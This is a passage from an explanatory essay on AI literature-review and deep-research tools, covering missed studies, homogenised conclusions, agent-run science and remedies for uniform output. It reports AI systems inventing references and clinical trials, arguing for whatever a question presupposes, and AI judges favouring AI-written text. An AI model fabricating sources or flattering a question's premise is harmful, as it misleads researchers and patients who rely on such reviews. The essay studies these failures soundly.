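| Uncited statements judged correct | 95.8% | 92.2% |

The surveys cited 153 works on average, so a report with ten references could contain at most 6.5% of them. OpenAI's figure is therefore low partly because its reports cite few works. Gemini's reports cited more than three times as many but shared only about five references with the survey, compared with about four for OpenAI's.

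Li and colleagues give less weight to the share of a survey's references that a system finds, because many of those references support the same point. Another team of experts would also have chosen somewhat different papers, and a paper missing from the survey may still be relevant. Ten well-chosen references may be enough for a short overview, but not for a systematic review, which is supposed to include every study that fits its rules. The specialized systems did better than ordinary models with search tools in some respects. OpenAI's reports matched their sources far more often than those of its o3 model with search (78.9% against 31.4%), although the two found about the same share of the literature.

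In a newer test, René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam started with 48 replications he already knew of in research on charitable giving. Replications repeat earlier studies to see whether their results hold. In October and November 2026, he checked how many of the 48 fifteen AI literature tools could find. According to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track, the best tool, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third. Most found fewer than ten, and all fifteen together found only half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples didn't help. The test covered only one subject, but the omissions matter because failed replications can challenge a common view.

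For the five drug trials, suppose a tool has a one-in-three chance of finding each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one trial with no effect and at least one with an effect is

$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\right)\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\right) = \frac{95}{243} \approx 39\%$$

In the other 61% of searches, the reviewer would see no disagreement. The review might then read as one-sided because the search was poor, and a better way of combining studies wouldn't help.

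### What experts made of AI-written reviews

In early 2025, a group of London eye doctors asked four AI systems to write a review article on oculomics, the study of the eyes for signs of disease elsewhere in the body. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Gemini's review was well structured but lacked depth, and Perplexity's was too general. The review by the agent Manus supposedly drew on nearly 300 sources, but many were missing from its reference list. OpenAI's was the most convincing, so the doctors gave it to experts and non-experts to assess.

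Much of the feedback on the AI-written review was favorable. One expert thought it was a good first draft that a mid-tier journal would probably accept. Another wanted more synthesis and critical appraisal, but added that most narrative reviews by people also lack these and aren't as good. Non-experts struggled to distinguish it from a review written by a person.

The experts also found that the review cited articles that don't exist, credited some of them to real researchers, and described clinical trials that never took place. In several places it paraphrased earlier reviews instead of the original studies, and one expert said the review was essentially paraphrase, with no new insights. Ong and colleagues noticed a preference for commonly cited and mainstream ideas. When they supplied a list of references, this preference weakened somewhat and there were fewer invented references.

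The doctors covered one topic, which they chose because they knew it well, and they didn't count how often the mainstream view displaced another. Their account is useful expert testimony, but it concerns systems that are nearly two years old.

Some newer tools produce far fewer invented references because they search a database of papers before writing. In September 2025, the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* tried to trick one of them, Consensus, into making up sources. The writer asked about an imaginary disease and about fake papers cited in a US government report, checked many of the references Consensus returned, and found no invented ones. The writer also asked eight AI platforms four medical questions and judged their overall accuracy "really good".

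Consensus was less impressive at weighing evidence. For some questions, it draws a colored bar showing how many papers fall under yes, possibly, mixed or no. On whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the bar leaned heavily toward yes, but according to the text below it, there isn't enough evidence in humans. The bar appeared to count every paper equally, whatever its quality, so five studies of cells in a dish could easily outweigh one large trial in patients.

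Answers to the same question also differed in whether they explained why studies disagree. The writer asked Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen is during pregnancy. All three answers mentioned a possible risk to the child's brain development, but only one added that the illness the mother was treating might be responsible, which could explain why some studies find a risk. The wording of the question mattered too, as it did for the bottled-water reports. A question about the "benefits" of cupping, which uses suction on the skin, produced a sympathetic answer, while one about the "scientific consensus" produced a skeptical answer based on different papers.

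Invented references are the easiest of these faults to catch, because a reader can look each one up. Finding an omitted study takes a separate search. Neither check would reveal a bad average. A review of the five drug trials could cite every trial correctly, copy every number accurately and still mislead readers by averaging the results and concluding that the drug has a small benefit.

### Two reviewers who use the same model

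In a systematic review, scientists typically guard against such mistakes by having two people screen the studies separately and then compare their decisions. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of the relevant studies, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject the same relevant study only 1% of the time.

If both rely on the same AI model, their mistakes will probably coincide more often. When each reviewer has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both make the same mistake is

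$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer has an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), both are wrong 6.4% of the time. The second reviewer then catches only about a third of the first one's mistakes, compared with nine-tenths if their errors were independent. The two reviewers would also agree more often, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the review had improved.

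Bekkers's results suggest how far real tools are from independence. If each of the fifteen had found just 10% of the replications, and which ones it found had nothing to do with what the others found, together they would have found

$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%$$

The best tool found a third of the replications by itself, and all the tools together found only half. The tools may share databases or ranking methods. Some replications may also be hard for anyone to find, which would lead two human librarians to miss the same ones too.

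Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decisions depend on the same system and so go wrong together. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a common prediction in earlier work that researchers' analytical choices will become more alike as they rely more on one model. This could do more damage in science than in most fields, because errors come to light partly when other people are free to analyze the data differently.

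Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Torres's newsletter also describes a team in a protein design competition that used one agent to coordinate, one to do the work and one to review it. The separate reviewer helped but couldn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

Using different models should help more. Another issue, *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), mentions a preprint in which AI peer reviewers' recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between models. The models clearly don't all repeat one another, but some of that spread may only reflect how strict each one is. One model could recommend rejection six times as often as another while both missed the same faulty statistic.

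### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

Reviews also influence which studies come next, because researchers often look in them for open questions. The largest test of AI-generated research questions is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was, and whether they would be willing to pursue it.

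The clearest gap was in substantive null hypotheses, which are hypotheses that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular drug does nothing for a certain disease. Every model proposed these far less often than the human authors did. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the authors had experience and preliminary results that the models lacked. However, the gap remained when the researchers gave the models more information and when they tested systems with web access.

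Models that answer without reasoning first tended to converge on similar hypotheses, while reasoning models were as diverse as the human authors. This is evidence against the claim that language models always have the same few ideas.

The scientists had biases too. They preferred probable and familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however good its ratings. They all knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the study can't separate their opinions of the ideas from their opinions of AI. Most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did may differ from the rest.

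Bao and colleagues suggest that these preferences could narrow science even if the models' suggestions are varied. If a hundred researchers each receive ten quite different hypotheses and pick the safest one, their studies may be much alike.

AI judges disagreed with the scientists. They rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, and gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high scores. Given two hypotheses, one judge, a deep-research system using OpenAI's o4-mini, picked the one that scientists considered more novel only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is another case of lost independence, because a judge trained on much the same text as the AI that wrote the hypotheses may favor the same things.

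### Reading the trend in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues then looked for signs of the same patterns in published work. They collected 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 and used a program to search each abstract for null statements, such as a report that two things are not associated. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained none. The share without null statements had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encourage researchers to publish negative results. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that share rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

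They also used embeddings to place every paper on a map of its field. After 2022, the center of each field moved faster. In medicine, the papers spread out briefly and then drew closer together.

The timing fits an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The program can't distinguish whether a null statement is a prediction, a finding or a habit of phrasing, and it misses any that appear only in the full paper. AI may also lead researchers to use large datasets, where even small effects reach statistical significance, so that fewer null results appear without anyone avoiding them. Other things changed around the same time, including the end of the rush of pandemic research, which could have affected medicine in particular. When the researchers had a language model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, the share of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone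 probably isn't the cause. To show that AI is responsible, they would need to know which authors used it and for what.

Missing null results distort reviews, whatever the reason they are missing. If the three drug trials that found no effect are never published, the two published trials show an average effect of 0.6. An AI reviewer could find every published trial, combine them correctly and still recommend the drug at any dose.

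Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports a similar association in grant proposals. Proposals with more signs of AI use were less distinctive in meaning, at both of the funding agencies studied and among both submitted and successful proposals. The researchers say this may partly reflect clearer writing that better matches what reviewers look for. Another possible explanation is that researchers with conventional projects are quicker to use AI.

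### When agents do the research

In some recent experiments, AI agents choose the questions as well. According to Clauday's *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader*, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang compared 37,802 research ideas from four agent systems and six language models with human-written papers in the same areas. The AI ideas clustered more tightly than the human papers and stayed closer to the literature that both had started from.

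This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models are as diverse as scientists, but the different setups may explain why. Bao and colleagues gave the models a puzzle from a specific paper, so the variety of the puzzles may have carried over into the answers. Tang and Yang's agents started from existing literature and had to find their own direction, which is closer to what a deep-research system does when someone asks it to find gaps in a field.

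Earlier research found that people judged AI ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared when experts carried out both sets, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. An idea can therefore seem original when proposed without leading to original work. The survey also describes a six-day test in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same open problems as two human teams. The agent completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made substantive progress.

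*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail the broadest test of AI-run research, which appeared in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models. People provided the budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents reviewed one another's work, and about two-thirds ran on Claude models.

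Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. These are the average differences on a ten-point scale:

| Quality | AI studies compared with human preprints |
|---|---|
| Matching claims to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

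The lead in rigor is impressive, but the overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. The other 34 did not differ significantly from the human preprints. AI judges also often favor AI writing, so the rigor scores may be somewhat inflated. The lower novelty score is harder to dismiss because this bias would tend to raise it.

The gap was much wider in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a test, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A solution that beat the best existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in an experiment they had built themselves and stopped there. But conferences select papers partly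 for novelty, and nobody had filtered the agent studies that way. The preprints are a fairer comparison, and the gap there was less than half a point.

The agents seem to have lost some variety by watching one another. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Many of them also ran on the same model families and so had the same blind spots as reviewers.

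AI reviewers were much more useful when they could test a criticism. Those that only read the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When one agent turned 276 written criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion. The data didn't depend on any model's judgment, so these tests were closer to an independent check.

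These agents also readily reported negative results. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The lack of null hypotheses elsewhere may therefore be related to what people ask models for and reward.

But the agents often misread those results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect exists. A trial with about 44 patients that finds an effect of 0 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.59 to 0.59, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. An AI reviewer that accepted these abstracts' conclusions would count a series of small, inconclusive trials as a firm consensus that the treatment doesn't work.

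## What restores disagreement and distinctive claims

A useful remedy for AI reports that sound alike has to add claims that are true and that a reader can use. A developer could easily make reports on income inequality vary a great deal by listing six theses and having the system pick one at random, but the reports would be no better informed. Most researchers have measured only how much the output varies, so part of the answer has to come from thinking about what each remedy does.

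### Searching for the other side

An agent that searches for "causes of rising income inequality" will mostly find pages that explain the rise, so the obvious fix is to search for criticism as well. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for reporting a population's opinions that uses three query templates to search for sellers' positive experiences with a company or product, their biggest complaints, and the factual information they share. Together these queries find documents that ordinary similarity search ranks low.

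For inequality, the three might be evidence that it has risen, criticism of that evidence, and how economists measure it. Suppose, as before, that 2% of all pages on the subject take an unusual view, but that 25% of the pages found by the critical query do. An agent that reads five of those pages has a chance of

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

of seeing the view, compared with 64% if it reads 50 pages at random. The 25% is a guess, but two extra searches cost very little.

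*DIVERGE* (2026) gives a model an answer, asks it for a question that the answer would fit, and then searches with that question. If the answer is that inequality has barely risen after taxes and benefits, the question will probably include the words "taxes" and "benefits", which the dissenting papers use. Another prompt has the model refine an answer from a chosen perspective while correcting doubtful statements and qualifying unsupported ones.

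These methods work only if the model can think of the opposing view. A human reviewer who can't think of it can look for it in the papers that cite a well-known study, since critics usually cite the work they attack.

Developers can also grade the searches. *AgentDisCo* (2026) scores a deep-research agent's plans and queries from 0 to 10 for diversity, partly on whether they explore different standpoints, such as those of users, experts, policymakers and the market. But an agent could search from all four standpoints and still assume in every query that inequality has soared.

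Efforts to restore disagreement can go too far. Under one of *WARP*'s grading prompts, the answer that covers more viewpoints wins, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space. That is reasonable for sellers' opinions, because a rare complaint is still a real seller's experience. In a review of 20 drug trials, it would give far too much space to the four that missed a real effect by chance. An agent should look for dissent when choosing what to read, but still weight each study by the quality of its evidence.

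Agents sometimes return opposing evidence even when asked only for support. PHP Boy Scout (2026) gives one anecdote in *My best finding came from the model I trust least*. The blogger asked a research agent to back up a claim they had been making for weeks, and the agent returned the evidence against it.

### Material that other users lack

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, November 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. The models chose *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked which book will change your life, and computer science 90% of the time when asked what to study. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund.

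Collier then told the models to avoid the obvious answer, and they converged on the same second choice. The inequality example shows why this could happen. A model with strong typicality bias might blame technology 92% of the time, trade 7% and weaker unions 1%. If we rule out technology, it would blame trade about 88% of the time. The instruction gives the model no information about the user, so everyone who sends it is again likely to get the same answer.

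Specific detail about the user's situation did change the answers, and so did giving the model a random number to choose with. If a user mentions a debt at 20% interest, the model has a good reason to recommend paying it off instead of buying an index fund. A random number also changes the recommendation, but it gives the model no reason to prefer the new one. If a thousand users asked for a book, it would spread them across several titles without helping any of them find a better one. String Seed of Thought, a method that develops the random approach further, uses random strings as its source of variety, according to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026).

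The experiment has limits. Collier worked alone. The models had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds) or memory of the user, so everyday chatbots may vary more. An independent recount of the data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. The questions were requests for personal advice, not research. Many financial advisers would also say "index fund", so agreement isn't necessarily a fault.

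Neely draws the lesson for companies, which can supply their own data, unusual sources and first-hand conversations. Someone commissioning a literature review could supply paywalled papers, unpublished results or notes from a talk with a dissenting researcher. The London eye doctors' trial offers some support for this, since the preference for mainstream ideas weakened somewhat when the doctors supplied a reference list. Collecting the material takes time, and the user has to judge its quality.

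### Asking for a thesis

If a report ends with "it depends", the user can ask for a conclusion. This is easy and may well produce a firmer report, but a firm claim can be just as common as a balanced one. Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) reports on an experiment with 14 models in which 35 of the 41 substantive answers made the same firm criticism, that people put group loyalty, social approval or a preferred story ahead of the truth.

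A request for a thesis should also not specify which side to take, because a system will readily argue for whatever the question assumes, as the bottled-water reports showed. It would be safer to ask for the conclusion the evidence best supports, the strongest evidence against it, and a finding that would overturn it. No published test appears to show whether asking this way makes research reports more accurate or only more confident.

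### Assigning perspectives

Another approach is to have the system research a subject from several perspectives. The best-known example is STORM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2024 to write Wikipedia-style articles. It simulates writers with different perspectives, who question an expert that answers from web sources. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), STORM then organizes its sources into an outline and writes a report with citations. Its successor, Co-STORM, adds a discussion among several agents and a mind map that changes as they talk.

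Assigning different perspectives helps with search because a labor economist and a tax lawyer would ask different questions about inequality. But if the same model plays both, their opinions may be much the same even if their vocabulary differs.

*More Is Not More* (2026) tested whether instructions could make such a discussion more varied. Five agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with fixed personas, discussed 100 questions over three rounds. For the last two rounds, the agents received one of four instructions: continue, seek agreement, bring out real disagreements, or add a position nobody had expressed. The last three all produced more opinions than the instruction to continue, but none made the opinions more different from one another on average. Asking for new positions even lowered the average difference, apparently because the agents added opinions that fell between existing ones.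 The result covers only this design, but it suggests that the number of points a panel of agents produces is a poor measure of how varied its opinions are.

Perspectives work better when they come with different knowledge. In *INDIBATOR* (2026), agents proposed and debated new molecules, and each agent had a profile based on facts about a different scientist. They did better than agents that all shared one profile and agents that each had a very large profile combining many scientists' knowledge. On most measures, the agents with the shared profile did worse than agents with no profile. The paper concludes that the benefit came from the difference in perspectives, not just the amount of knowledge. But the large profile had room for only half of the scientists, so missing knowledge could explain part of why the agents using it did worse.

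This is some of the better evidence that variety can improve results, because the researchers scored the molecules themselves as well as how much they differed. For a literature review, the equivalent would be to give one agent the tax data and another the household surveys, instead of telling one to be an optimist and the other a pessimist. Running several agents takes more computing, and somebody still has to combine what they find.

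### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who traced typical answers to raters' preference for familiar text, also developed a workaround called verbalized sampling. A model asked for a joke about coffee tends to give the most typical one. With verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes and a probability for each. The most typical response to that request is a varied set of jokes, which should be closer to the variety the model learned from raw text.

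The published prompt asks for five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that limit makes the output more varied. At five responses per call, generating 20 jokes takes four calls to the model instead of 20. The researchers found that quality drops if a single call asks for too many responses.

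In creative writing, the method increased variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking directly, and people's ratings of the writing rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more. Zhang and colleagues also tested commonsense reasoning and safety and found no loss of factual accuracy.

Asking for probabilities may not be what helps, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers to a question, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain request for up to 100 answers, but 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. With up to 1,000 answers, the gap was about two points. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, because listing answers is a different task from writing stories. But anyone who finds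 the probabilities awkward could reasonably start by asking for a list.

A user could ask for five possible theses on American inequality instead of five complete reports in one call, pick two or three, and have the system research each one. The probabilities attached to the theses show roughly how typical each one is, not how likely it is to be true. A thesis marked 0.04 could be either a neglected insight or an idea that most economists have sensibly rejected.

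### Five ways to reword a prompt

*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that more varied output would need changes in training, partly because a sampling method called min-p had made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts because, as they pointed out, one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in variety over standard methods.

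They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each, with a plain request and five alternatives:

- ask for a creative metaphor
- ask for an original, memorable one that avoids clichés
- ask for inspiration from an unexpected field
- tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- tell it to consider what most models would write, then choose something else

All five prompts produced more varied answers than the plain request on most measures. With the poet prompt, one model's answers spread across an effective 28.9 dimensions, up from 17.4. Longer answers can't explain the gains, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

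But varied text doesn't necessarily contain more ideas, so the researchers also had a model sort the answers by core idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may contain new ideas, and others may just be obscure. The researchers did not determine whether the metaphors were good.

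Prompting is easy, and companies can build such wording into their products so that users don't have to think of it. It clearly makes answers less repetitive. But research reports would gain very little from more varied ways of saying that technology caused inequality.

### Several reports and one reader

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question again. The trade site Search Engine Land describes research in which a team repeatedly asked AI tools for brand recommendations. The chance of getting the same list twice was under 1 in 100. Some answers named two or three brands and others ten or more.

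Asking a different model usually adds more variety than asking the same one again. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a tool that puts "top three" questions to 12 models, asks each for its independent opinion and scores how closely it agrees with the other eleven. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku, the most independent, to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After looking through some of the answers, the tool's creator thought outliers were more likely to be interesting than to be better than the consensus. For example, Gemini suggested terracotta for an adult's bedroom, while the other models recommended green, cream and greige.

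*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single model gave more diverse answers, and covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values, when it thought in different languages. This could help with reviews of research published in several countries, though the paper doesn't test that.

What happens to the reports afterwards matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a system includes a certain rare claim in 20% of its reports and a common one in 80%, and that a user orders five reports:

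| Chance that the claim reaches the reader | Rare claim | Common claim |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 20% | 80% |
| Five reports, all read | 67% | over 99% |
| Five reports, merged to keep what at least three include | 6% | 94% |

Someone who reads all five reports is more than three times as likely to see the rare claim as someone who reads one. But if an AI merges the five and keeps what most of them agree on, the reader is less likely to see the claim than if they had ordered a single report.

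Merging reports by agreement helps filter out invented studies, since a claim that appears in only one report may be based on one. If a system makes a particular mistake in 20% of its reports, running five reports also gives that mistake a 67% chance of appearing at least once. So instead of counting reports, a person should check each claim that appears in only one report against its source. This checking is the slow part of the method, since the reports themselves take minutes.

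The table also assumes that the runs are independent. If the system includes the rare claim in 40% of reports on half of subjects and in none on the other half, the average is still 20%, but the chance of seeing it in at least one of five reports drops from 67% to 46%. simplycurious.blog's *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (2026) draws a comparison with investment portfolios, which benefit from holdings that don't move together rather than from the number of holdings.

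### Training for variety

Developers can also train the model further. In survey tests by Skobelev and colleagues, training on about 3,000 human answers brought small models close to the human level of variety, but a little training could move them further from it.

Simple arithmetic explains part of that risk. Take the earlier shares of 50% for technology, 30% for trade and 20% for unions, at which two people give the same explanation 38% of the time. Now suppose a model copies the shares it sees in *n* people's answers. Its own answers will match with an average probability of

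$$0.38 + \frac{1 - 0.38}{n}$$

That comes to 50% with five answers but less than 39% with 100, because a small sample often misses the rarer explanations or exaggerates the common one. Real training is more complicated, since a model's earlier tendencies can push it in either direction.

The researchers also proved a limit on how wrong the variety can be:

$$\left| C_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{model}} \right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

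Here *C* is the chance that two answers match, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. A model that imitates people closely must therefore be about as varied as they are, but a model can be that varied without imitating them closely. For example, a model that gives unions as the explanation in 50% of its answers, trade in 30% and technology in 20% has exactly the human level of variety but ranks the explanations in the reverse order of their popularity. Even a perfect match would only reproduce what people think, including their mistakes.

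Applying the method to reports would take a lot of data. A survey answer is one choice from a short list, while a report contains hundreds of choices, so even 3,000 expert reports might be far too few. Wang and colleagues' collection of financial reports is about that size and covers only one country's market.

Other researchers train models to produce variety on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses reinforcement learning with special markers in the prompt, each meant to produce a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users steer variety, and reports that this kept models exploring during later training in mathematics and programming. Variety helps there because a grader can test 20 different solutions and keep the one that works. A disputed question about inequality has no such test, so the model might learn to give 20 different wrong answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* also observes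 that most evaluations measure either variety or quality, but not both.

Variety between models may also matter in the long run. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested how well models predict real text after training on AI output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled what the models wrote, and retrained them on it for ten rounds. A single model did best at first because it saw all the data, but its performance deteriorated quickly, and four models did best over all ten rounds. Differences between the models preserved accuracy as well as variety. These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, but the result suggests a reason to want AI companies to train on different material, even if each model performs somewhat worse.

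### Commissioning a literature review

Someone ordering an AI-written review can combine the easier remedies. None of the studies tested them all together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Word the question neutrally. Ask "how has income inequality changed, and by which measures?" instead of "why has inequality soared?" Tested in part: opposite wordings led a system to opposite conclusions, but there is no direct comparison with neutral wording.
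2. Supply material the system may not find, such as paywalled papers and known critics of the standard view. Collier's experiment tested specific detail on everyday advice, and the eye doctors tried a reference list on one review.
3. Request separate searches for supporting evidence, criticism and methods. *WARP* uses a similar technique for opinions. Its value for literature reviews is an inference.
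4. For a systematic review, have a person search the usual databases too. Bekkers's test supports this, since fifteen AI tools together found only half of the replications he already knew.
5. Before any writing starts, have the system list each study's sample, method, measure and result, with the passage that supports them. Giving the writing model original extracts improved citation accuracy in one test. That it also preserves explanations for disagreement is an inference.
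6. Ask for about five possible conclusions, including unlikely ones, and choose which to investigate. Researchers have tested this on stories, jokes and short answers, but its use for reviews is an inference.
7. Order reports from at least two different models and don't let an AI merge them. Tests show that different models vary more than repeated runs of one. The advantage of keeping the reports apart follows from the arithmetic above, but nobody has tested it on reviews.
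8. List the claims that appear in only one report and open the source for each. Keep a claim if the study exists, supports it and is sound, however few reports mention it. This is ordinary good practice, and its effect on AI-written reviews is untested.
9. Choose the thesis last, and have someone who knows the field try to refute it. This too is an inference. It is also the step that takes the most expertise, because a reviewer who explains five conflicting drug trials by their doses has to know whether a dose effect is plausible.
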